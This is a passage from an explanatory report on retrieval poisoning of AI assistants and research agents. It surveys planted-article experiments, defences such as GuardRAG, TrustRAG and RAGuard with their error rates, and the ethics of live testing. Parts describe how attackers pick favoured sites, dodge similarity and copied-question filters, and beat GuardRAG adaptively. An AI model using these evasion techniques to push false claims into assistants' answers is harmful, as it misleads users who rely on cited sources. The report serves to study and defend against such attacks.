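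The choice of site had a large effect on ranking. In the travel test, one article of each pair went on a site that the assistants often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the favoured site appeared first in all five cases. The researchers then kept adding posts to the less favoured sites. The most successful site needed 20 posts before any assistant picked one up, and a self-hosted WordPress blog had no citations within a week even with 40 posts. However, in the paper's list the article on the favoured site is always the one that praises the destination, so the assistants may have preferred the praise, although this seems unlikely to explain why 40 posts went uncited.

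Germain needed only one article on his own website. His site was already established and no other pages competed on his subject, whereas the destinations were real places that other pages described. Together, the results suggest that an attacker with an obscure site needs an equally obscure subject.

Posting more articles on a favoured site brought more citations, though with diminishing returns. In a test on Sohu, an invented topic with one article received 24 citations across the ten assistants, and another with 20 articles received 128. Each article count was tested on a different topic, so the topics may explain some of the difference.

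The assistants' own filters are the hardest part to study from outside. DeepSeek did not cite any of the articles in the main test or on the ten additional inventions. This can mean that the model read the text and rejected it, or that the text never reached the model. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw without requiring it to search. It searched in only 29% of cases, so most of the attacks had no chance to work. DeepSeek had cited web pages for 87% of the 120 initial questions, so a simple failure to search is an unlikely explanation for its result. Its index may have lacked the articles, or DeepSeek may have ranked them too low or filtered them out.

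Qwen never cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol in 15 days, but it cited articles on the other two topics on the first day. It could evidently find some of the researchers' posts, so a general block on new posts can't explain why it never cited the protocol. The cause must be something about the topic or the questions.

Assistants also resisted falsehoods in a live test that planted nothing. NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions based on false stories that China, Russia and Iran had already spread, so the test exposed nobody to new ones. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. But reporters and fact-checkers had probably covered many of these stories, so the chatbots may have had good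 pages to draw on. Germain's hot-dog contest and the Cactus Gravity Protocol had no such coverage when the tests began.

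## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defence can miss a poisoned passage or remove an honest one that the user needed. The miss rate is the share of poisoned passages that get through, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest passages removed. Neither rate means much without the other, because a useless filter that deleted everything would have a miss rate of zero.

### Leaving out pages that anyone can edit

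The simplest defence is to block sources that anyone can post to. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Co-STORM, one of the open research agents they attacked in their WARP simulation. They blocked eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions with and without the block. WARP plants its text on those platforms, so the block stops it completely.

Blocking pages seemed to lower report quality only slightly. A grading model scored each report from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. But Co-STORM also read fewer pages, 10.2 per question instead of 12.5, and ran no extra searches to replace the blocked ones.

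Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score captures the loss, because it mainly reflects how well the underlying model writes up whatever material it has. A report on cancelling Xfinity might read just as smoothly without the advice of a customer who had managed it. They also measured the variety of the sources, which fell slightly, from 0.604 to 0.585. That measure compares texts by meaning, so it may miss what is distinctive about informal, first-person accounts. They state in their abstract that blocking makes reports worse, but this claim rests more on the value of such accounts than on the measured difference.

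A blocklist also covers only the sites on it. Thomas Germain's hot-dog article was on his own website, and Liu and colleagues posted some of their test articles on Sohu, so this block would have stopped neither. A company has more control over its own files because it can limit who adds them, though an employee with permission could still add a poisoned one.

### Judging each passage by its wording

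A system that does read open sources can check each passage before giving it to the model. One long-standing check measures perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text's words lower probability. Garbled texts such as Zhong and colleagues' should have unusually high perplexity.

WARP's planted sentences, written by GPT-4o-mini, were more fluent than what people post on Reddit, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have tended to delete real posts and keep the poison. Zhang and colleagues used three measures of fluency to compare 300 real snippets with 300 poisoned ones of similar length. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best measure reached 0.675, and only when fluent text counted as suspicious.

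A perplexity filter's miss rate depends heavily on who wrote the poisoned texts. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found that the filter missed all of the original PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions, but only 6% of the medical texts they wrote themselves from the same attack's template.

A language model could also read each passage and judge whether it looks manipulative. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many extra model calls this would take but did not test its accuracy. Checking only user-generated content would add 7% to 11% to an agent's model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. A small classifier built for the job would take less compute to run, but it would need labelled examples of poisoned posts, and no collection of these exists yet. The classifier might also discard honest advice just for naming a brand.

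Some filters look for traces of a particular attack. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) presents FilterRAG, which was designed against PoisonedRAG. A small model first answers the question from each passage alone. FilterRAG then counts how often words related to the question or that answer appear in the passage, and divides by the number of different words there. A high score counts as a sign of poisoning, because PoisonedRAG packs the question and the false answer into a short text. An honest entry on a page of frequently asked questions also puts a question and its answer in a short text, so it could score high too. An attacker who stops copying the question leaves fewer related words for the filter to count.

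### Comparing the passages with one another

A false statement can look ordinary, so other defences examine how the retrieved passages relate to each other. According to *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026), RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage or small group of passages separately, then combines the answers.

This design can offer a guarantee, which is easiest to see with a plain majority vote. Each planted passage controls one vote, and it may also have displaced a genuine passage that would have voted for the truth. In the worst case, then, each planted passage reduces the correct answer's lead by two. If the lead without an attack is L votes and the attacker gets p passages into the prompt, the correct answer still wins whenever

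L > 2p

Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves ten passages about the Marlow 2. Six yield the correct answer, that it does not remove lead, one yields the wrong answer, and three don't address the question. At worst, two planted passages replace two of the six correct ones, and the correct answer still wins the vote by four to three. Three planted passages can make it lose by three to four.

The guarantee is weak when few of the retrieved passages are relevant, which was true for most of the questions that Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked. If two passages give the correct answer and the others give none, one planted text can produce a tie. Keeping passages apart also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two pages, but it should disrupt attacks such as InceptionRAG that split a falsehood between two texts.

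ReliabilityRAG instead looks for a large set of passages that do not contradict each other and answers from those. This works while most passages are genuine, but if enough planted passages agree with each other, they can form the largest consistent set.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, treat close agreement as a warning sign. Their system retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-identical copies and groups the rest by meaning. It then gives every group of at least three passages a score:

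suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) ÷ spread

Relevance is the group's similarity to the question, and spread is the average distance of its passages from the group's centre. Five planted texts with a relevance of 0.8 and a spread of 0.3 would score about 4.8, while three genuine passages with a relevance of 0.7 and a spread of 0.6 would score about 1.6. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring group and passes the rest to the model.

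Jiao and colleagues compared the three systems on HotpotQA. They gave each system the same ten passages per question, three or five of which were PoisonedRAG texts. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | GPT-4o, three poisoned | GPT-4o, five poisoned | Llama-2-13B, three poisoned | Llama-2-13B, five poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 30% | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG | 30% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
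| ReliabilityRAG | 16% | 46% | 18% | 48% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 8% | 3% | 6% |

RobustRAG helped the older Llama model but hardly affected GPT-4o. ReliabilityRAG helped against three poisoned passages, but against five, GPT-4o did worse with it than with no defence. GuardRAG did best throughout, though its designers chose the test conditions and ran the rival systems.

They also tested GuardRAG with more recent models against three kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded on 0% to 13% of questions with GPT-5 and 0% to 16% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Their main comparison with an undefended system includes neither model, so it is unclear how much of this resistance came from GuardRAG and how much from the models.

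An attacker who knows how GuardRAG works can succeed more often. Jiao and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who wrote 15 candidate texts per question, tried them against the defence and planted the five that were least alike. The success rate rose to 23%, compared with 77% without GuardRAG.

GuardRAG uses its score to choose which group of passages to remove, but not to decide whether any group should be removed, so it can delete honest passages even when nobody has attacked. Ordinarily this did little harm, but accuracy fell from 90% to 72% when Jiao and colleagues added honest passages that paraphrased each other. News reports of the same event often paraphrase each other, so this could be a common problem on the web.

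TrustRAG also groups similar passages and removes suspicious ones, then has the model check what remains against its own knowledge. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code for the grouping stage on the original PoisonedRAG texts. Given ten passages per question, half of them planted, that stage removed 99.6% of the planted passages and 12.2% of the honest ones.

That test was easier than it sounds, because the attack planted five similar texts per question and the filter is designed to detect such similarity. When the system retrieved only five passages, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no passages for 84. Deleting the planted passages was correct, but it doesn't show that the filter can pick out a false passage among genuine ones. Deleting every passage also leaves the model to answer from its training, which is little use for questions about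 a company's private files.

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) looks for a single passage with too much influence on the answer. The system answers the question from all five retrieved passages, then answers it five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. It treats a passage as suspicious if leaving it out changes the answer a lot, and as more suspicious if leaving it out also makes the model more certain. It removes the most suspicious passage before writing the final answer.

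No attack succeeded in any of the defended tests when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, but even without the defence the attacks succeeded on only 3% to 10% of questions. Each condition had between 33 and 190 questions that could be attacked, and the researchers have not yet tested the defence on PoisonedRAG's texts. The defence also has to generate six answers where an ordinary system generates one, although an operator running its own model can process most of them together.

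RAGuard can remove an honest passage when it is the only one with the answer, because that passage also has a large influence on the output. It also fails when planted texts support each other, because if it removes one, another still produces the same false answer. GuardRAG misses one or two planted texts because they are too few to form a group that it would remove. Two planted texts that make the same claim in different words might therefore get past both defences.

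### Warnings, source records and citations

Instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence would be much cheaper to run than any of these filters, but it backfired when Dahal and Xiong tested it on Llama-3-8B with a low dose of PoisonedRAG texts. Endorsements of the attacker's claim, as judged by another model, rose from 35 to 61 out of 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

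They do not establish why the warning backfired. InstructRAG, which has the model reason about which passages to trust, also did badly in Jiao and colleagues' comparison. When five of the ten passages were poisoned, it raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 30% to 87%. A model that judges claims by how many passages support them would tend to accept the attacker's claim in that situation. Both results come from models released in 2024, so they may not apply to a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often flagged possibly coordinated pages in the SearchGEO simulation.

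A system can also give more weight to sources with a good record. Kumar and Sahaym built this into their own filter, but in their test data the source's identity alone revealed whether a text was poisoned, so they do not count the results as evidence that the method detects poison. A real platform such as Reddit contains both honest and false posts, and a low weight for the whole site would penalise both. Weighting individual accounts would be more precise, but spammers already build up ordinary posting histories to make their accounts look genuine.

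An operator with access to a model's internals can check them for signs of poisoning. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector trained on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The detector caught about 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones. The models were small and are now old, the largest being Llama-2-13B. A company that rents a closed model cannot use the method, because it never sees the activations. The detector also doesn't supply a correct answer when it flags a poisoned one.

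Checking the finished text is even harder. Zhang and colleagues compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. Each pair was more similar than clean reports on different questions about the same topic, because the attack changed only a small part of the text. An operator would not have the clean report for comparison.

The remaining defence is for users to check the citations. In WARP, Co-STORM always cited the poisoned page, so a careful reader could have opened it and seen that the recommendation came from a stranger's comment. Other agents sometimes cited fewer of the pages they retrieved, and poisoned text can influence a report that doesn't cite it. None of these evaluations measured how often readers check citations, or how often those who check notice a false claim.

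### Ranking passages is not the same as filtering them

Most filters score each passage and remove those above a threshold. AUROC measures whether poisoned passages tend to score higher than honest ones, not whether the threshold is in the right place. Suppose two honest passages score 0.01 and 0.02, and two poisoned ones score 0.10 and 0.20. The AUROC is 1 because both poisoned passages score higher than both honest ones, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove neither of them.

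Where the threshold should be depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule from decision theory. If a missed poisoned passage does ρ times as much harm as a wrongly removed honest one, the filter should remove any passage whose probability of being poisoned is at least

1 / (1 + ρ)

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and about 0.05 if a miss is 20 times as harmful. The rule works only when the scores are accurate probabilities, and scores learned from one set of poisoned texts may not be accurate for another.

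Kumar and Sahaym demonstrated this with a filter they had trained themselves, which had partly learned to treat short texts as poisoned. It caught every poisoned text in a medical collection, where the poisoned texts were much shorter than the honest ones. When they padded the poisoned texts to a normal length with shuffled words that added no meaning, the AUROC fell only to 0.953, which is still high. But at its original threshold, the filter missed 98.6% of the poisoned texts. With a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it would have missed 32.1%.

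A different kind of model trained on the same features avoided this failure, missing nothing in the same test. But it too failed once the researchers also removed the copied question from the planted texts.

That copied question is a problem for much of the research, because a filter tested on PoisonedRAG's texts can score well just by checking for it. Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter by Cheng and colleagues (also called RAGuard, but unrelated to the one that leaves out passages in turn). When they deleted the question from the original texts and changed nothing else, the filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76% and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. In this case, both the ranking and the threshold had depended on the copied question.

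If an attacker leaves the question out of a poisoned text, the text is harder to detect but may also be harder to retrieve. The retriever still selected 93% of these shortened texts in Kumar and Sahaym's collection of about 24,000 documents, but only 48% in Zou and colleagues' much larger database.

Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. In eight, the poisoned texts definitely contained the target question, and in five they had another giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. A high detection rate may therefore reflect how the researchers wrote the poisoned texts. Twelve of the evaluations reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice. These problems don't prove that the defences fail, and TrustRAG's grouping stage still removed 98% of the planted passages after the question was taken out.

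Their own evidence is limited because they used 40 test questions for each collection and re-implemented most of the defences themselves. Checking for these giveaways helped them predict which collections would make detection look easy, but often gave the wrong prediction for a particular defence and attack.

### What a blocked attack leaves behind

Dahal and Xiong criticise measuring defences by attack success rates, because a defence can stop some false answers and cause others. It might, for instance, delete the honest passage that had kept a planted one from changing the model's answer. They therefore record four answers to each question, with and without poisoned passages and with and without the defence.

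In an invented example, an attacker poisons the shop's database, and customers ask the shop's assistant 100 questions about the Marlow 2. Without a defence, the assistant gives the attacker's answer to 60, the correct answer to 35 and no answer to 5. Each row of the table shows how the assistant answers one of these groups of questions after the shop adds a defence.

| Answer without the defence | Attacker's answer with it | Correct answer with it | No answer with it |
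|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer (60) | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Correct answer (35) | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| No answer (5) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total (100) | 40 | 32 | 28 |

The shop could truthfully say that the defence blocks half of the successful attacks, 30 out of 60. But it also introduces 10 new false answers, so the total number of false answers falls by only 20. Correct answers also fall, from 35 to 32, because most of the blocked attacks end in no answer. The defence may still be worthwhile for a question about lead, where no answer is safer than a false one, but the attack success rate alone doesn't show the loss of correct answers.

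Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG on HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B. The defence prevented 20 answers that contained the attacker's claim but introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100. When they planted more texts, the defence prevented 65 and introduced only one.

The even split was partly an effect of the scoring. Like Zou and colleagues, they had counted any mention of the attacker's answer as a success. They then read the 40 changed answers and found that 16 of the 20 prevented attacks were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 introduced ones were. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. A language model acting as judge counted 35 endorsements of the false claim without TrustRAG and 11 with it, a benefit that the usual scoring had hidden.

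The judge wasn't fully reliable either. In a check of 95 answers, it produced a definite verdict on 69, and 64 of those matched the human readers' verdicts. It produced verdicts less often when the task was to determine whether answers were correct. On 200 HotpotQA questions without any poison, it could not classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open how much TrustRAG harms ordinary answers, which is the drawback an operator would most want to know about.

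They also found that a detector can fail as an attack grows. One detector raised an alarm when the gaps between the passages' retrieval scores looked unusual. On HotpotQA, with the same threshold, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks at the lower dose of poison but none of 96 at the higher dose. A planted passage stops standing out from genuine ones when most of the retrieved passages are planted.

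Removing most of the planted passages may not be enough, because a single false passage can still change the answer. RAGDefender, another filter based on similarity, removed 88% of the planted passages in Kumar and Sahaym's test but left an average of 0.58 per question.

### What commercial providers disclose

All of these evaluations used open systems or models that the researchers had connected to their own retrieval software. None measured the filters of a commercial assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's agent cites little user-generated content, but their citation counts don't show whether that is because OpenAI blocks or downgrades it.

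Google has said that its spam policy covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, and Microsoft has reported that some attacks on assistants' memories no longer work as they once did. To judge a provider's filter, researchers would also need its miss rate, its false-positive rate and the kinds of poison used to measure them. They cannot get this information for OpenAI's or Google's research agents through retriever interposition.

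## Why not prove the attack by carrying it out?

Outside researchers would have to publish a poisoned page on the live web to find out how OpenAI's and Google's research agents treat it. Zhang and colleagues refused to do this because it would "pollute the public information environment, which we consider ethically unacceptable". They did not want to misinform real users or leave false text in search indexes and web archives. Chen and colleagues also kept the attack pages they wrote for SearchGEO off the web. They did not manipulate live rankings, buy advertisements, register deceptive domains or host harmful software.

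Both papers state this position in a few sentences. The argument behind it has several steps, and some are stronger than others.

### What a planted comment could do to other people

Suppose the Marlow 2 were a real jug sold in shops, and it did not remove lead. A research group wants to know whether commercial assistants would recommend it on false evidence. The group plans to post a comment in a popular forum thread about water filters, reporting a laboratory test in which the jug removed all lead. For two weeks the researchers will ask several assistants which jug to buy, and then delete the comment.

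The researchers need only the answers to their own questions, but the test can also mislead other people, who haven't agreed to take part. In the WARP simulation, Co-STORM named the invented product in 31% of its reports. If the live comment worked equally well and 1,000 other people asked similar questions during those two weeks, about 310 of them would receive the false recommendation. This objection is weak when almost nobody asks about the subject, as with Thomas Germain's hot-dog contest.

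The harm depends on what the planted pages claim. A parent with lead pipes might replace a filter that works with one that doesn't, and the maker of the better filter would lose a sale. Nobody can buy an invented product, but a stranger could start using its name. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini supplied a command to install a skill that did not exist. If the planted pages had been public, someone else could have published malicious software under the skill's name.

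The forum's moderators, often unpaid, would have to deal with the comment if they noticed it. One comment adds almost nothing to the spam that a large forum already handles, so this is the weakest objection to a small test. The objection is stronger when researchers post repeatedly or moderators respond with stricter rules. The restrictions on r/biohackers, for example, affected honest members as well as marketers.

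Deleting the comment may not remove every copy. Liu and colleagues found that Doubao kept citing their deleted articles. An archive of Reddit, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used to get full threads for their simulation, Arctic Shift, could also keep a comment after its author deletes it. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Nobody had deleted that joke, so it shows only how long a falsehood can last if left alone.

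A developer might also collect the comment as training data while it is online, but the live tests provide little evidence on whether this happens.

The researchers also can't find out whom they have misled. Even if a forum counts the visitors to a thread, it has no way to tell how many of the assistants' answers draw on it, and the companies that run assistants don't give outsiders this information. A medical researcher who discovers a mistake has a list of participants to contact, but the group testing the Marlow 2 would have no such list, so it could not warn the parent who had bought the jug.

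### Applying the Menlo principles

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) sets out four principles for research on information and communication technology. The first three, respect for persons, beneficence and justice, come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to medical and behavioural research. The fourth is respect for law and public interest.

An ethics board might decide that the jug test needs no review. Under the US rules that *The Menlo Report* cites, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, or data through intervention or interaction with that person. The group would collect answers from assistants and record nothing about the people who use them. But Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues recommend considering whether an activity could harm people, even if they are not its subjects.

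**Respect for persons** normally requires informed consent. Forum readers can't give it without learning that the comment is false, and the researchers can't identify the assistants' users in order to ask them. A board can waive consent, but the rules quoted in the report set four conditions:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
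- The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.
- Where appropriate, the researchers give people further information afterwards.

The jug test fails the first condition because its false claim concerns lead in drinking water. It probably fails the second, since people could make worse decisions about their health. It arguably meets the third, because a public test of this kind can't obtain everyone's consent. It can meet the fourth only in part, because a correction in the thread would reach people who return to it, but not those who saw the claim in an assistant's answer.

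The report also suggests that network and platform owners may sometimes be able to consent on their users' behalf. The forum's owner might consent for its members, and an AI company for its customers. But several companies' assistants can read the same public thread, so one company's permission would not cover the others' customers.

**Beneficence** requires researchers to reduce probable harms and increase probable benefits. The report specifies that the benefits must be to society, not to the researchers. A simulation can already show whether a model accepts the false test result, so the live test would add only findings such as whether the forum keeps the comment and whether the assistants find it. The group could learn much of this with a harmless claim, so using one that puts people's health at risk would add little useful knowledge.

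**Justice** concerns who bears the burdens of research. Researchers should not choose subjects merely because they are convenient. The group has a better reason for choosing a forum, because it wants to study sources that anyone can edit. The distribution of burdens is harder to defend, because moderators and people worried about their water would bear the risk, while any improvement in the assistants would benefit everyone who uses them.

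**Respect for law and public interest** requires researchers to check the laws, contracts and private agreements that apply to their work, including the forum's terms. Whether breaking those terms is wrong in itself is a separate question. The principle also calls for transparency and accountability, but the comment works only if its readers don't know who wrote it. The researchers could disclose their methods only afterwards.

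The proposal therefore does badly on three of the principles and is mixed on justice. Most of the trouble comes from the group's choice of a health claim and a busy public forum, both of which it could change.

### When outcomes and duties point in different directions

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) explains why careful researchers can disagree about the same experiment. Consequentialist ethics judges an action by its results, while deontological ethics starts from the duties people owe one another and the rights that go with them.

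In one of their scenarios, researchers discover a security flaw in an implanted medical device. The manufacturer has closed, so nobody can repair the flaw, and the scenario assumes that nobody will ever exploit it. If the researchers disclose the flaw, frightened patients may have the device removed and lose years of life. That possible harm is a reason to stay silent, but the duty to respect patients' right to make an informed choice is a reason to disclose.

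A poisoning test can produce the same conflict. Suppose researchers knew that a false post about an invented jug would harm nobody's finances or health, and that the result would lead a company to fix a serious weakness. A consequentialist would approve of the post, but someone who believes in an absolute duty not to deceive would reject it, because the researchers would be telling anyone who read the thread something they knew to be false.

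Kant's rule against treating people purely as means is harder to apply. The researchers want to mislead the assistant and would be happy if no other user asked about the jug, so those users are bystanders rather than means. That makes the test less objectionable than one that depends on deceiving users, but it still exposes them to a risk they did not accept.

Real tests lack the certainty of these scenarios. Kohno and colleagues distinguish between judging an action by its actual outcome and judging it by its likely outcome. If the comment about lead happened to mislead nobody, it could be excusable by the first standard but still wrong by the second, if harm had been likely. Before an experiment begins, researchers and ethics boards can judge it only by its likely outcomes.

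They also describe rule utilitarianism, which asks which general rule would produce the best results. This matters because many groups study poisoning. Chen and colleagues alone prepared 264 files of attack content on health, finance, law and consumer technology. A rule that let every group publish its test material could do a lot of damage, even if any one group's poison might do little.

Both frameworks rule out a live test with the claim about lead, one because it risks harm for little extra knowledge and the other because it deceives people. They give different answers about harmless deceptions, which account for most of the reasonable disagreement about live tests. Kohno and colleagues warn researchers not to use either framework to justify a decision they have already made.

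### Two experiments on unsuspecting communities

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the operating-system kernel used by most web servers. Using false names, they emailed the maintainers a few small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced new flaws. The researchers later said they had warned the maintainers before anyone added the flawed code.

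The dispute became public in April 2021, after more faulty patches arrived from the same research group. A senior maintainer banned contributions from the entire university, and Linux developers re-examined hundreds of its earlier patches and found most of them sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Kohno and colleagues write that both the open-source and research communities judged the experiment unethical, and that the researchers and their ethics board had failed to recognise it as research on human subjects.

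Like forum moderators, the maintainers protect a shared resource and have to spend time on material that a researcher has disguised as an honest contribution. The Linux case also shows that the clean-up can be far larger than the experiment, because people who discover one deception may start to doubt everything from the same source.

The comparison holds less well for the risk to users. A flaw in Linux could expose a vast number of computers, whereas a false comment about a jug would usually do less damage. But the Minnesota researchers' main safeguard was that maintainers review a patch before it goes into the kernel, which gave the researchers a chance to stop it. The jug test would lack that safeguard on the many forums that publish comments immediately and review them later, if at all.

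The second precedent is a study of how persuasive AI-written comments are. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand such comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers did not disclose that the comments were AI-written, although the community's rules required it. Some comments claimed invented identities, including that of a sexual-assault survivor, and some used personal details that a model had inferred from a user's earlier posts.

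The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers argued that the subject was important and that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible. They told the moderators only after collecting the data. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, and Reddit threatened legal action. The university warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish its results.

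Like the Zurich experiment, the jug test involves undisclosed posts, broken community rules and a lack of consent. But the Zurich experiment is the more serious intrusion on individuals, because the researchers needed real people to read the comments and respond, and they tailored some of the comments to those people. A poisoning researcher could succeed without any forum member seeing the comment.

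The jug test could reach further than the Zurich comments, which mainly affected members of one community. The Zurich researchers knew which users they had replied to, but in the jug test an assistant could pass the claim about the Marlow 2 to people who have never visited the forum and whom the researchers couldn't contact. The outcry over the Zurich experiment shows that a good research question and an ethics review don't guarantee that the affected community will accept the result, though it doesn't prove that every undisclosed post is wrong.

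### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of live testing can point out that marketers and propagandists already poison these sources. A single research post would make little difference compared with the output of the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues mapped. *The Menlo Report* gives this argument some support, since it advises boards to compare the risks of research with what people already experience online. Its example is a researcher who runs malicious software to study it and might accidentally infect other computers.

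The researcher in that example takes precautions against the infection, whereas the jug test is meant to get the false claim into an assistant's answer. Researchers can also study material from real attacks without adding any of their own, as Tang and colleagues, NPR and NewsGuard did. This makes it harder to establish what caused an answer, but the more common real attacks become, the less researchers need to create new ones.

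Companies might dismiss a simulation as unrealistic, with some reason, since Chen and colleagues describe their figures as estimates for a controlled environment and not direct predictions of success on the live web. A live result also shows that the text got past the company's own ranking and filters, which a simulation of an open agent cannot show.

Simulations can still lead to changes. After Zhang and colleagues released an early draft, several online communities reported real attempts to manipulate AI answers and changed how they moderated posts. However, these changes came from mootherators rather than AI companies, and the moderators also had their own evidence. A live result does not guarantee a response either. Six of the ten companies that Liu and colleagues contacted acknowledged the report and described it as a reference for future improvements, which is not a promise to fix anything.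 Google did clarify its spam policy after Germain's experiment, so a public demonstration may have more influence than a private report. That experiment needed only a claim about a hot-dog contest rather than a dangerous one.

The best argument for live testing is that harmless text on a researcher's own website may mislead nobody. Nestaas and colleagues came close to this by using invented products on their own domain. Someone who believes that publishing falsehoods is always wrong, or that any false page pollutes the web, could still object, but neither objection involves a person who is likely to suffer. If the page also states that it is a test, readers who open it are not deceived, though an assistant might leave out the warning.

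Journalists can also argue that their work serves the public interest. Germain's article taught a large audience something a technical paper might not have. *The Menlo Report* addresses researchers and their institutions, so it does not cover journalists. But a false health claim misleads readers just as much when a journalist writes it. The public-interest argument also weakens with repetition, because a second demonstration like Germain's hot-dog contest would teach the public less than the first. Publicity can also spread the falsehood further, as Germain suspected his own BBC report had done.

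### When a limited live test is defensible

These replies leave room for some live tests. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Whom it could mislead | What the researcher can undo | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim about lead, posted on a forum | Anyone choosing a filter | The original comment, but not copies or answers | Not defensible |
| An invented jug, recommended on a forum | Anyone choosing a filter | The original comment, but not copies or answers | Hard to defend |
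| An invented statistic in a real public debate | Anyone interested in the debate | The original post, but not copies or answers | Hard to defend |
| An invented subject on the researcher's own labelled website | Mainly people who search for the invented name | The page, which can also display a correction | Defensible if harmless |
| A true but distinctive statement on the researcher's own website | Nobody, if the assistant reports it accurately | There is no falsehood to withdraw | Defensible |

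An assistant could recommend the invented jug to someone who has never heard of it and only asks for "the best water filter", but almost nobody will ask about an invented technology whose name exists only on the researcher's page. Researchers can check beforehand that the name isn't already in use. Before paying a vendor to promote their invented imaging technique, Liu and colleagues looked for existing traces of it in ten assistants and three search engines.

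Labelling the page doesn't necessarily ruin the experiment. The disclaimer in the bixonimania research did not stop chatbots from describing the disease as real. If an assistant reads the label and warns the user, that result is also useful, although it doesn't show how the assistant would treat an unlabelled falsehood.

A test needs a clean-up plan even if its subject is harmless. Liu and colleagues logged the address and status of each post they controlled, added research notices to posts they could still edit, and watched for other people sharing the material. Researchers should also decide in advance what would make them end the test early, such as another website repeating the claim as fact. Such a plan is unreliable if they pay a vendor to publish the text.

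By these standards, the articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol are the easiest part of Liu and colleagues' study to defend, even though they appeared on other companies' sites. The study's articles about junior programmers and real travel destinations are harder to justify, because people make decisions about both subjects.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that studying commercial or policy subjects with more competition would require "more careful preregistered, benign study designs", in which researchers register their plans before starting. Such a study could use a true statement. For example, researchers could test a real jug, publish an unusual but correct measurement, and see which assistants repeat it. This would show whether a new page can reach the model on a competitive subject, but not whether the model would have repeated a false statement.

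## How can feasibility be shown without the attack, and what does that leave unproved?

A feasibility demonstration is evidence that an attack would work, obtained without carrying it out on deployed services and their users. An attacker has to publish a text, keep it online, get it retrieved and get the model to repeat it. Researchers can test some of these steps on real systems and simulate or assume the rest.

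The table lists seven methods, roughly in order of how close they come to the service people use.

| Method | What a success shows | What it leaves open | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy of a corpus | A planted text can outscore honest ones and change the answer | Whether an attacker could place it there, and whether a live search would find it | Nobody |
| Fixed-context replay | The planted text caused the change in the answer | Whether the assistant would have retrieved it | Nobody |
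| Retriever interposition | Live searches return the target page, and the agent uses the added text | Whether the text would stay online, and how a closed product would treat it | Nobody |
| One's own account or company tenant | The text gets past a commercial product's own ranking and filters | Whether an outsider could write to a real customer's sources | Nobody, if the account is only for testing |
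| Measuring the opportunity alone | The live service has an opening | Whether using it would change an answer | Nobody is misled, but logs may record strangers' requests |
| Harmless marker content | Outside text can reach a deployed assistant's answers | Whether a harmful or disputed claim would get as far | Anyone who comes across the marker |
| Test run with the provider | How the commercial product treats a false text | Whether a website would publish the text and keep it | Nobody, if only the researchers' requests receive it |

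### One comment, seven methods

Suppose researchers want to know whether a forum comment claiming that the Marlow 2 removes lead could change an assistant's advice. They could add the comment to a private copy of the forum and search it with an open retriever, as Zou and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages. They could also use fixed-context replay, as SIREN did, by adding the comment to a saved copy of a page that an assistant had retrieved. Neither method shows that the assistant would have found the comment.

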